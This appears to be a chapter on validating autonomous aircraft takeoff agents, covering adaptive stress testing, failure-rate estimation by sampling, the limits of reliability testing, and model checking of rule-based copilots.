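Suppose the jet from the earlier trace, with V1 at 136 knots, loses its right engine after V1. The agent has to stay within 30 feet of the centreline until liftoff. The program can vary the failure speed and the crosswind from the right, which pushes the nose the same way as the failed engine. An invented search might go like this:

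| Run | Engine fails at | Crosswind | Largest deviation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 knots | 0 knots | 22 feet | +8 feet |
| 2 | 138 knots | 10 knots | 26 feet | +4 feet |
| 3 | 139.5 knots | 10 knots | 25 feet | +5 feet |
| 4 | 136.5 knots | 10 knots | 27 feet | +3 feet |
| 5 | 136.5 knots | 18 knots | 31 feet | −1 foot |

The program kept the crosswind because it lowered the robustness. Raising the engine-failure speed in run 3 increased the robustness, since the rudder is more effective at higher speed, so the program next tried a lower failure speed. All five runs followed the rules on stopping and continuing. A pass-or-fail score would not have guided the search until run 5.

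Real search programs vary many parameters at once. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) mentions two common methods, simulated annealing and Nelder–Mead. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck, and Nelder–Mead moves a small cluster of test points towards lower values. Either can still settle on a mild crosswind problem and miss a serious failure on wet runways, so the tester should restart the search from several places.

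Robustness values are of little use for on-off actions, so a search for wrong decisions needs a continuous quantity. For a late stop, this could be V1 minus the speed at the first stopping action. For a needless stop, it could be the gap between the agent's estimate of how likely it is that an engine has failed and the threshold at which it would stop, if the agent exposes that estimate.

### Adaptive stress testing

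A search that may use any weather will eventually find a gust that no aircraft could survive. Adaptive stress testing avoids such useless results by looking for the most probable way for the agent to fail. The tester supplies a probability for every disturbance, such as a gust or an error in the airspeed reading. If *x*₁ to *x*ₜ are the disturbances at successive steps of the takeoff, the search tries to maximise

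*p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × … × *p*(*x*ₜ)

among the sequences that end in a failure.

For example, suppose gusts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 knots and are independent from one step to the next. A single 20-knot gust followed by three calm steps has a relative likelihood of e⁻⁸. Four 5-knot gusts have one of e⁻², which makes them about 400 times as likely, although both sequences add up to 20 knots. If both push the aircraft off the runway, adaptive stress testing should return the four small gusts.

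Lee and colleagues treat the search as a game in which a second learning program plays the weather against the agent. For an engine-out takeoff, it would work as follows:

1. The simulator starts the takeoff, with the engine set to fail at a chosen speed.
2. At each step, the search program chooses the disturbances and receives the logarithm of their probability as a reward, so likely disturbances earn more.
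3. If the agent fails, the program receives a bonus and the run ends.
4. If the takeoff ends safely, the program pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as the number of feet between the wheels and the edge of the pavement at the closest point.
5. The program plays thousands of takeoffs and learns which disturbances lead to the highest total.

The bonus and penalty have to outweigh the rewards for likely weather. Otherwise the program would score best by choosing calm air and letting the agent take off.

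To choose disturbances, Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree in which each branch is a disturbance it has tried. At each step it follows the branch with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *Q* is the average total reward after that branch, *N* is the number of visits to the current point, *n* is the number of visits to the branch, and *c* sets how much the program explores. The second term is large for branches the program has rarely tried. From time to time the program adds a new branch and completes the takeoff with random disturbances to get a first estimate of its value.

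The search doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. It can choose a random seed for each step and let the simulator turn the seed into gusts and noise. To return to an earlier point, it replays the same seeds from the start, which works only if the test bench produces the same results each time. The simulator also has to output the probability of each disturbance and the miss distance.

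### What searching found in collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The study defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction. After receiving an instruction, the pilots waited five seconds and then followed it perfectly.

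The program searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 iterations each, and found a near collision in 18. It also searched 100 three-aircraft encounters and found a near collision in 25. Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

The three-aircraft search exposed a design weakness in ACAS X, which coordinates aircraft in pairs. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. The system then instructed all three to hold the same vertical speed, so they approached one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

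Other failures were less useful. In some, a pilot flew the opposite way to the instruction for five seconds, or suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft just before they passed. Lee and colleagues considered such manoeuvres even rarer than their model implied, partly because the simulator left out the traffic alerts that pilots receive earlier. The search is only as realistic as the probabilities it uses. For example, a takeoff tester who treats each gust as independent of the last will rank failures wrongly if real gusts persist.

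The researchers also ran two simulators side by side to look for encounters in which only one system failed. They kept the ten best results from each of 2,700 starting points, or 27,000 in total. Of these, 28 were near collisions with ACAS X but not with TCAS. A matching search for the reverse found 39. The same method could compare a retrained takeoff agent with its previous version and find takeoffs that only the new version gets wrong.

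### What searching found on the runway

The experiments closest to a takeoff involve taxiing. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system in which a neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. An ordinary controller then uses these estimates to steer. Taxiing is much slower than a takeoff and involves no engine failure, but an agent that steers by camera during the takeoff run could have similar faults.

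In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested a taxiing system in the X-Plane flight simulator with a toolkit called VerifAI. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline and had to come within 1.5 m of it in ten seconds, then stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

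In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. Failures were so common that the researchers didn't need an optimiser to find them, but explaining them was harder. When they plotted robustness against each parameter, they found that TaxiNet performed poorly in the early morning and near an intersection with another runway, where the markings disappeared. Its performance was also erratic on clear afternoons.

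The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow appeared in the image shortly after noon. They repeated the clear-weather runs with shadows switched off, and the erratic behaviour stopped. To find out which component caused the failures, they gave the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate. The controller then met the requirement in every scenario that had failed, which showed that the network was the cause.

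They then retrained the network:

| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New images from random scenarios | 82% | 3.9% |
| New images from evenly spread scenarios | 83% | 0.6% |
| New images, with more from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

VerifAI could also find the weak spots without a person reading the plots. It used cross-entropy sampling, which draws a batch of scenarios and shifts later batches towards the worst ones. After about 1,200 runs on the network in the table's second row, 79% of the sampling probability lay between 1,400 and 1,600 m along the runway, around the intersection.

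Adding failed cases to the training data did not always fix the fault. When Fremont and colleagues continued training that network with extra intersection images, its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. A tester who reran only the failed scenarios after retraining could miss that the network had become worse in others.

In a second taxiing study, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a small network to steer a Cessna 208B at 5 m/s in X-Plane 11 (*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*). The network appeared to work. In 400 random runs, the aircraft was never more than about 1 m from the centreline after 20 seconds.

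The researchers then used adaptive stress testing to disturb the camera images, and counted a run as a failure if the aircraft strayed more than 10 m from the centreline. A verification tool calculated which small change to each image would alter the steering most. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changes of up to 0.027 per pixel caused no failure. At 0.028, the search drove the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. Random changes were far less effective, even with a limit of 0.035. Picking the worst of 5,000 random changes to each image never moved the aircraft more than 5 m from the centreline.

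With pixel disturbances limited to 0.035, the search found a sequence that steered the aircraft one way and then sharply the other, so that it crossed the centreline in the gap between two painted dashes. When the researchers replayed the disturbances from other starting points, only the runs that crossed in a gap reached the edge. That gave the developers a specific weakness to repair. The disturbances are less convincing, because natural conditions would not set every pixel to its worst value. Julian and colleagues suggest trying skid marks and puddles next.

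### Newer search methods

Later work has extended the search in different directions. For example, the program by Sartaj and colleagues varies flight commands instead of the weather, and learns which commands break the most requirements. It caused deviations in an open-source drone autopilot and found four types of fault in the displays of a ground control station.

The system built by Duvvuru and colleagues uses language models to draft scenarios from incident reports, and further models to turn each approved scenario into files for the simulator and the autopilot. It checks the files against fixed rules, rejects faulty ones, such as those with a wind above 50 mph, and returns the error to the model for correction. The resulting tests are varied, but the system doesn't choose the next run based on how close earlier runs came to failure. A takeoff tester could use these scenarios as starting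 points for falsification.

Other researchers want the system to detect during operation when its perception is unreliable. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) also studies taxiing, using a network that gives a probability for each of five positions across the taxiway. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies a related idea to landing. For such agents, the search should target runs in which the network is confident but wrong. The 2026 studies described earlier, on coverage at DLR and on language-model copilots by Yuan and colleagues, focus more on measuring and scoring tests than on searching for new failures.

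### What a clean set of runs can support

Suppose that an agent fails each takeoff with probability *p*, and that the runs are independent. The chance of *n* takeoffs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 simulated takeoffs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the agent's failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 without a failure.

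| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Time at 90 seconds each | Time at 50 times real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 7.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 days | 1.5 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 month | 15 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 8.6 years | 2 months |

One failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/*n*. The tester has to count every failure, including those that look like bad luck.

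The bound applies only to the mixture of scenarios that produced it, so a bound for airline service needs runs sampled from the operational profile. The 300-run plan does not sample its runs this way. Neither does running one scenario 300 times with the same seed, which gives no more information than a single run.

Small samples can look persuasive in a plot. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) reports taxi runs from nine starting positions. Every run stayed on the runway and converged near its centre, but the paper rightly adds that these runs give no guarantee. Even if the nine positions had been chosen at random, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 28%.

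### Turning search results into a rate

A search generates dangerous scenarios far more often than they would normally occur, so the share of searches that end in failure greatly overstates the risk. Lee and colleagues' search of ACAS X found a near collision in 18% of two-aircraft encounters. They also report ordinary simulations of a later version, in which the rate was about 0.017% over nearly six million encounters. The versions and some details differ, but most of the thousandfold gap arises because the search was designed to cause collisions.

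The probabilities that adaptive stress testing assigns to failures help rank them, but they are not failure rates. For example, one of the ACAS X encounters had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which describes one exact sequence of movements. The chance of any similar failure is found by integrating the density over all the neighbouring sequences.

Importance sampling can recover a rate from runs that favour dangerous scenarios, provided the tester knows how strongly they favour them. Each failure gets a weight,

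*w* = *p* / *q*

where *p* is how often the scenario occurs in service and *q* is how often the test draws it. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

The earlier example of an agent that fails half the time within 2 knots of V1, and never otherwise, shows the effect. If 100 of 300 runs fall in that band, the agent fails 50 runs, or 17%. Suppose that only 2.9% of engine failures in service fall in the band. Each failure then has a weight of 0.029 / 0.333, or 0.087, and the estimate is

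50 × 0.087 / 300 ≈ 1.45%

This is the rate that even sampling would give on average, but it rests on about 50 failures instead of four or five.

The estimate is unbiased only if the test can sample every scenario in which the agent might fail. If the tester leaves out snow and the agent fails only on snow, the estimate will be zero no matter how many runs the tester does.

A run's weight is the product of the weights at every step, so weights become unstable when the test changes the probabilities of many events in one takeoff. If the test makes each of 40 gusts twice as likely as in service, the run's weight is 1/2⁴⁰, or about one trillionth. A single failure with an unusually large weight can then dominate the estimated failure rate.

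In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) estimated failure rates using a neural network that chooses the disturbance distribution according to the aircraft's current state. They trained it on simulated runs so that it gradually produced failures in roughly the proportions in which they would naturally occur. Two of their four tests involved aircraft: a collision-avoidance system and the system that stops an F-16 from hitting the ground. Their true failure rates, estimated from ten million ordinary runs, were about 2.2 and 6.6 in 100,000 respectively.

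Each method then had 50,000 runs, in which ordinary sampling would expect only one failure for collision avoidance and three for the F-16. The average errors, as a share of the true rate, were:

| Method | Collision avoidance | F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy method | 26% | 113% |
| Earlier reinforcement-learning method | 91% | 94% |
| Delecki and colleagues' method | 18% | 9% |

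The earlier reinforcement-learning method underestimated failure rates by about 91% on average, making the systems look roughly ten times safer than they were. The cross-entropy method concentrated on intruders approaching from below and largely missed those from above. Anyone testing takeoffs should check a new method the same way, on an agent with a known flaw and a failure rate high enough to measure by ordinary sampling.

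Every such estimate depends on *p*, which *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) calls the operational likelihood model. It has to come from flight data or expert judgement. Weather records can supply much of it for takeoffs, but the timing of engine failures near V1 is harder to establish because so few occur.

### Splitting the risk between normal and engine-out takeoffs

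Some parts of *p* are simple enough to handle by splitting takeoffs into classes. Suppose, for illustration, that an engine fails in one takeoff in 100,000. If *r* is that share, the agent's overall failure rate is

(1 − *r*) × normal failure rate + *r* × engine-out failure rate

Suppose that the agent completes 300 random takeoffs of each class without a failure.

| | Normal takeoffs | Engine-out takeoffs |
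|---|---|---|
| Share of all takeoffs | 99,999 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Bound within the class | 1% | 1% |
| Contribution to the overall bound | About 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from normal takeoffs. Ten times as many engine-out runs would leave the overall bound at about 1%, while ten times as many normal runs would cut it to about 0.1%. To bring it near one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million clean normal takeoffs. (Strictly, for the sum to hold with 95% confidence, each class needs a slightly higher bound, about 3.7/*n*.)

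The engine-out runs still matter because an agent that crashed after every engine failure would crash in one takeoff in 100,000, ten times the target rate of one in a million. Three hundred engine-out runs are plenty to expose such an agent. A search is also most likely to find problems worth fixing in these runs.

Jets flown by human crews overrun the runway after a rejected takeoff about once in 4.5 million takeoffs, according to the FAA. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent does no worse would take 13.5 million simulated takeoffs without an overrun. A hundred computers, each running at 50 times real time, could finish these in three days. The result would be valid only if tyre failures, false warnings and loading errors occurred in the simulation about as often as they do in service.

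### Very low failure rates

Aviation often sets much lower target failure rates for its most critical systems, usually fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend this figure as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. However, they argue that nobody can demonstrate that complex software meets this target.

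In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure. That would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies tested at once.

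Developers can repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement, but testing may still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

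Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those it seldom triggers. They cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long period without failures can show that it did not.

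Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run very fast. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough on average to reach the first failure. They exclude flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

A takeoff agent falls in between. It handles many readings a second but works for only a minute or two per flight. Littlewood and Strigini suggest stating flight-control requirements per flight, since the risk is concentrated at takeoff and landing. Showing that the agent fails no more than once in a billion takeoffs would then require 3 billion runs without a failure. A thousand computers, each simulating at 50 times real time, could complete them in about two months if the agent can run that fast. Test time alone is therefore less of an obstacle than it was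 for Butler and Finelli.

Littlewood and Strigini's other condition, that the tests be statistically representative of real use, is much harder to meet. If the scenario model leaves out a hazard that occurs once in a million takeoffs, or the simulator reproduces it wrongly, the agent could fail a thousand times more often than the bound allows and still pass every test, however many are run.

Adding a second agent as a backup does not avoid the problem. If two agents each fail once in 100,000 takeoffs, they fail together once in ten billion takeoffs only if their failures are independent. Two networks trained on similar images could both misread the same shadow. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates.

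Others have replied that reliability is still worth measuring even if extreme targets are hard to reach. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

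Modest failure-rate targets are still worth testing. A simulator running at 50 times real time can complete 3,000 random normal takeoffs in an hour and a half. An agent that needlessly rejects one takeoff in 200 would fail about 15 of them.

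## Checking a rule-based copilot by simulation and by model checking

Simulated takeoffs cannot cover every possible sequence of events. Model checking uses a program to examine every state that a formal model of the agent can reach and determine whether a stated property always holds. This is practical for agents that follow explicit rules, because their decisions involve a limited number of states. In 2018, Siddhartha Bhattacharyya and four colleagues used both methods on a copilot for normal and engine-out takeoffs, and the model checker found a fault that had never appeared in the simulator.

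### A copilot made of 15 rules

The team wrote the copilot in Soar, a framework for building agents from rules. Soar keeps what the agent currently knows in a working memory. When the memory's contents meet a rule's conditions, the rule can fire, and its actions change the memory. Rules usually come in pairs, with a "propose" rule that suggests an action suited to the situation and an "apply" rule that carries it out.

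The copilot acted as pilot monitoring while a human flew. The team wrote its 15 rules from the Boeing 737 handbook procedures for a normal takeoff and for an engine failure. Under the engine-failure procedure, the crew rejects the takeoff if an engine fails between 80 knots and V1. In both procedures, each callout also starts the next task, so a copilot that omits a callout can hold up the human pilot. A text-to-speech program spoke the callouts.

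A connecting program read the aircraft's speed, height, attitude and position from X-Plane and wrote them into working memory every 200 ms. An aircraft accelerating at 2 m/s² gains about 0.8 knots between updates. Each rule then ran within 100 ms.

The team flew the copilot through multiple scenarios and injected engine faults at various times. It did not report how many scenarios it ran, the speeds at which engines failed, or how often the copilot failed, so it is unclear whether any engine failed in the last few knots before V1. The flights show that the copilot could work through its procedures, but they cannot support an upper bound on how often it would fail.

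### Turning rules into timed automata

The team wrote a translator that converts Soar rules into timed automata, the input for a model checker called Uppaal. A timed automaton is a diagram of states with clocks attached. Formally, it consists of

(*L*, *l*₀, *C*, *A*, *E*, *I*)

where *L* is the set of locations, *l*₀ the starting location, *C* the clocks, *A* the actions, *E* the edges between locations and *I* the invariants. Each edge has a guard, which is a condition that must be true before the automaton can follow the edge, and may reset some clocks to zero. An invariant is a condition that must stay true while the automaton remains in a location.

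The automaton's full state is (*l*, *u*), where *l* is its current location and *u* is the clock readings. It can wait for a time *d*, which changes the state to (*l*, *u* + *d*), or follow an edge to a new location.

Clocks can take infinitely many values, so the theory sorts the values into groups. If a model has one clock and compares it only with whole numbers up to 2, there are six groups: exactly 0, between 0 and 1, exactly 1, between 1 and 2, exactly 2, and above 2. All the values in a group allow the same next moves, so the program needs to check each group only once.

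The translator turned each Soar rule into an automaton with two locations, Start and Run.

| Part of the Soar rule | Part of the automaton |
|---|---|
| All the conditions, joined by "and" | Guard on the edge from Start to Run |
| The actions | Changes to variables on that edge |
| The rule's ability to fire again | An edge from Run back to Start |

Soar decides for itself when a rule fires. The automata need a scheduler to do that job:

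1. The scheduler checks whether the copilot has reached its goal.
2. If not, it broadcasts a signal called Run_Rule.
3. An automaton whose guard is true moves from Start to Run and changes the variables.
4. The changes make other guards true, and the scheduler returns to step 1.

The next Run_Rule signal also sends the automaton that fired back to Start.

The translator covered only part of Soar. For example, it handled two of the twelve "preferences" that Soar uses to choose between proposed actions, and it could not translate arithmetic in a rule's actions. Anyone using such a translator has to confirm that the agent contains only supported features, because otherwise the proof is about a different agent.

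### The four properties

The rules react to airspeed but do not produce it, so the team added an automaton that updated the airspeed at every step. The team then checked a set of properties and published four of them. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, a poster by Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues on related work, explains the notation. `p --> q` means that *p* always leads to *q*, and `A<> p` means that *p* is guaranteed to hold eventually.

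| | Requirement in words | Formula, with shortened names |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | An airspeed greater than 80 knots leads to the "airspeed alive" call | `airspeed == 80 --> operator == callaa` |
| R2 | The copilot always makes the "airspeed alive" call eventually | `A<> operator == callaa` |
| R3 | The copilot always calls "rotate" eventually | `A<> operator == callrotate` |
| R4 | The copilot abandons the takeoff if an engine fails below the threshold speed | `abandon == true --> applycallAbandon_0.Run` |

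The team built one model of the normal takeoff and another of the engine-out procedure. R4 held on the engine-out model. On the normal model, Uppaal stopped with an out-of-range error while checking properties such as R1, R2 and R3.

### The counter that never overflowed in the simulator

The error came from a workaround. Soar checks for a change in working memory on every cycle. If nothing has changed, it declares an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it. The copilot did not need subgoals, so the programmers added a counter that increased while the copilot waited for the next event. This kept working memory changing, but the counter had no upper limit.

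In the simulator, some event always occurred before the counter could overflow, but the model checker followed the counter to its limit. The team concluded that the copilot could, in some sense, time out during a long period without events.

How much this matters depends on the size of the counter, which the team did not report. If the counter goes up by one every 100 ms, a 90-second takeoff adds only 900.

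| Counter | Highest value | Time to overflow |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 32,767 | 55 minutes |
| 32-bit | About 2.1 billion | 6.8 years |

With a 16-bit counter, a copilot switched on at the gate could fail after an hour in the queue for the runway. The fault would be harmless in practice if the counter had 32 bits, and the error might arise only because the model uses a smaller range of numbers. A simulator could also have exposed the 16-bit fault, but only if a tester had thought to leave the copilot idle for an hour. An easy repair is to replace the counter with a value that alternates between 0 and 1, which also changes on every cycle but never grows.

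### What the proofs leave open

R1's wording refers to speeds greater than 80 knots, but its formula applies only at exactly 80. If the modelled speed jumped from 79 to 81, the formula would hold even if the copilot never made the call. In X-Plane, successive readings may be 0.8 knots apart, so the speed would seldom be exactly 80.

Changing "equal to" into "greater than" would not be enough. The airspeed stays above 80 knots after the call, so the formula would demand the call again and again. A better version uses a variable that becomes true when the copilot makes the call and then stays true:

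`airspeed > 80 --> airspeedAliveCalled == true`

R2 fills part of the gap because it requires the call on every path, but a call at 30 or 130 knots would satisfy it.

R4 has a more serious gap. Its formula mentions neither the engine nor the speed. It starts from an "abandon" flag that is already set, so it establishes that the copilot responds to the flag. It does not establish that an engine failure below V1 sets the flag, or that a failure above V1 leaves it alone. The second point needs a property of its own, such as

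`A[] not (stopStarted and speedAtStop > V1)`

where `A[]` means "in every reachable state". As Sogokon and colleagues point out about a similar proof for unmanned aircraft, the result depends on a formula that captures the intended meaning and a model that faithfully represents the aircraft.

None of the four formulas sets a deadline either, so a "rotate" call that came a minute late would satisfy R3. Uppaal can check deadlines, but the translation made little use of this, because it never reset a clock and gave no location an invariant. To require a call within one second, the tester would have to reset a clock when the aircraft reaches the relevant speed and check that the clock never passes 1 before the call is made.

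The aircraft model was also simple. The team used a first-order model of the aircraft's speed, which they planned to refine, and left out uncertainty because they treated the takeoff as deterministic. If the speed rises the same way every time and the rules fire in a fixed order, "every path" may mean very few. An exhaustive search is more useful when the model allows events to vary, for example by letting the engine fail at any speed, a reading stick at any step and the pilot take anything from zero to four seconds to respond. Each of these variations multiplies the number of states, so the tester may have to leave some out to finish the check.

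### Including the pilot in the proof

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, wrote requirements for the pilot as well as the agent, because a crew can stop too late even when the copilot follows its rules perfectly. They studied urban air mobility, meaning short passenger flights over cities. They again built a copilot in Soar and flew it in X-Plane, this time in an AW609 tiltrotor.

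The copilot helped with takeoff and landing, but the two emergencies in the study were an unreliable position sensor and a blocked landing pad. Someone testing takeoffs can therefore learn about the method from the study, but it provides no evidence on engine failures.

The proof had two stages. In the first, the tool AGREE took a contract for each member of the crew. The pilot had to answer every warning about an unreliable sensor with "agree" or "disagree". The agent had to keep using the current sensor unless a reliable alternative was available and the pilot agreed that the current one was unreliable. From these contracts, AGREE proved properties of the crew as a whole, for example, that the sensor in use does not change if the pilot disagrees.

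The second stage checked whether the agent's rules satisfied its contract. A new translator converted the rules into input for nuXmv, a model checker that can handle whole and real numbers without a fixed range. The researchers ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the landing scenario. The longest query took 140 steps.

The same approach would suit a rejected takeoff. In the earlier examples, VEF is 133 knots and V1 is 136, and the aircraft gains about 1.3 knots per second after a complete engine failure, so the crew has a little over two seconds before it reaches V1. If the agent's contract is to announce the failure within 0.5 seconds, and the captain's is to begin the stop within 1.5 seconds of the call, the two contracts together guarantee that the stop begins by V1.

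However, the captain's half is only an assumption, and pilots in the Qantas simulator study were often slower than that. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest checking such assumptions with a human in a simulator and enforcing some of them through the display, for instance by greying out a command when it does not apply. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that, later in the same project, the team also analysed what happens when the pilot responds late. The team then let the copilot learn how early each pilot wanted a sensor warning, and proved every requirement again for the new version.

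### The errors that the second study found

Bhattacharyya and colleagues list nine errors. Five were in the agent's design, two in the translation, one in the agent's requirements and one in the pilot's.

Some of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes. One pair of rules covered throttle settings below and above 0.9, but not 0.9 itself, and the throttle went past its maximum of 1.0. Another mistake left the "abort landing" flag set after the agent had dealt with the emergency. In a takeoff agent, a flag left over from a rejected takeoff could cause a needless stop on the next attempt.

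The researchers found another error when they compared the two stages. The contract required the agent to check that a replacement sensor was reliable before switching to it, but the agent's rules contained no such check. The researchers had designed the agent and the contracts in parallel, and some contracts had no exact equivalent in the rules, so they had to translate the intent of those contracts by hand. This manual translation weakens the overall proof, and they recommend building the agent from the contracts in future.

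Translation errors can invalidate a proof without any warning. Soar doesn't require programmers to state whether a variable holds whole numbers, real numbers or text, so the translator has to work it out. One wrong declaration caused nuXmv to "prove" every property that should have failed. As with a test bench, a tester can guard against this by including a few properties known to be false, such as "the copilot never calls V1". If the model checker accepts one of them, the fault is in the model.

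The researchers also had to decide which inputs the model would allow. With unrestricted inputs, nuXmv returned cases in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle and cases in which a faulty sensor recovered before the agent had diagnosed it. They then restricted the inputs using X-Plane data on the AW609. The first case is physically absurd for a healthy aircraft, but a loose connection could cause the second. As when choosing scenarios, a takeoff tester should remove only the impossible inputs.

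### Simulation and model checking as checks on each other

Sogokon and colleagues discuss earlier work by Webster's group on the Rules of the Air. The group later combined simulation and model checking on a larger scale. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues tested a program called the Executive, which makes the high-level decisions for an unmanned aircraft. They wrote 23 properties based on the Rules of the Air, interviews with experts about good airmanship, and the program's internal workings. Their model checker ran the agent's actual code, which avoids errors in translating the agent but takes longer.

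One property required the Executive to delete each fuel reading eventually, so that it would not confuse an old reading with a new one. The model checker found a violation in less than six minutes. The Executive received a fuel reading at three points in the flight but deleted it at only two. An old reading could have led it to accept a route without enough fuel for it. Simulated flights had not revealed the fault because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. After the repair, the model checker took almost two hours to confirm that the property held.

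An agent that kept an old V1 after a change of runway would have the same kind of fault. It would pass every test in which the crew entered V1 only once.

Simulation exposed a mistake in the model. To check that the aircraft always stayed at least 500 feet from another one, Webster and colleagues built a simple model of an avoidance manoeuvre. The closest distance was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in the flight simulator. They suspected that the turns caused the difference, because the modelled aircraft changed heading instantly. When they used the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second in the model, the closest distance fell to 929 feet. They did not determine what caused the remaining 109-foot difference, but they suggest that the time the aircraft needs to roll into a turn may be one cause.

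The 500-foot rule held in every version, but the original model made the manoeuvre look safer than it was in the simulator. If the rule had required 1,000 feet, the manoeuvre would have passed in the model and failed in the simulator. A takeoff model in which the brakes reach full force instantly would err in the same direction, underestimating the runway needed by 140 m in the earlier worked example.

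A simpler model can sometimes check more of the agent's rules than a detailed one. If the model reduces an intruding aircraft to a yes-or-no signal, the model checker can try both values and reach every branch of the rules. In a detailed model with positions and speeds, the other aircraft might never approach head-on, leaving some branches unchecked. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different levels of detail. For a takeoff agent, a yes-or-no engine-failure signal is enough to check the rules, but checking any property that involves runway length requires a model of speed and distance.

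### Dividing the work

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster recommend formal proof for the agent's decisions, mathematical analysis and simulated tests for the continuous control of the vehicle, and real tests for the hardware. They limit the proof to what the agent chooses given its beliefs. In the earlier example of an airspeed reading stuck at 110 knots, an agent that rejects the takeoff above V1 has still obeyed the rule "stop if an engine fails below V1", because it believes the aircraft is below V1. The proof is still correct even though the aircraft may run off the runway.

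Within that limit, proof is good at finding faults that appear only when certain events coincide. In one of Fisher and colleagues' examples, a satellite was correcting its path after a fuel leak when it received an order to move, and it tried to head for both destinations at once. The researchers discovered the bug when a proof failed. The takeoff faults below are invented, but they divide between simulation and model checking in the same way.

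| Fault in a takeoff agent | Simulation | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| A fire warning during the V1 call triggers two opposite commands | Exposes it only if a run hits that moment | Exposes it if the model includes both events |
| The agent keeps an old V1 after a change of runway | Exposes it only if a scenario changes the runway | Exposes it if the model allows the change |
| The spoken "V1" call takes a second to finish | Exposes it if the bench includes the speech system | Misses it if the model treats speech as instant |
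| The steering overshoots on a wet runway | Exposes it if the tyre model is accurate | Misses it in a model of the rules alone |
| Simulator and formal model use the same wrong braking figure | Misses it | Misses it |

Unlike simulation, model checking can rule out a fault in runs nobody tried, but only if the model can represent that fault.

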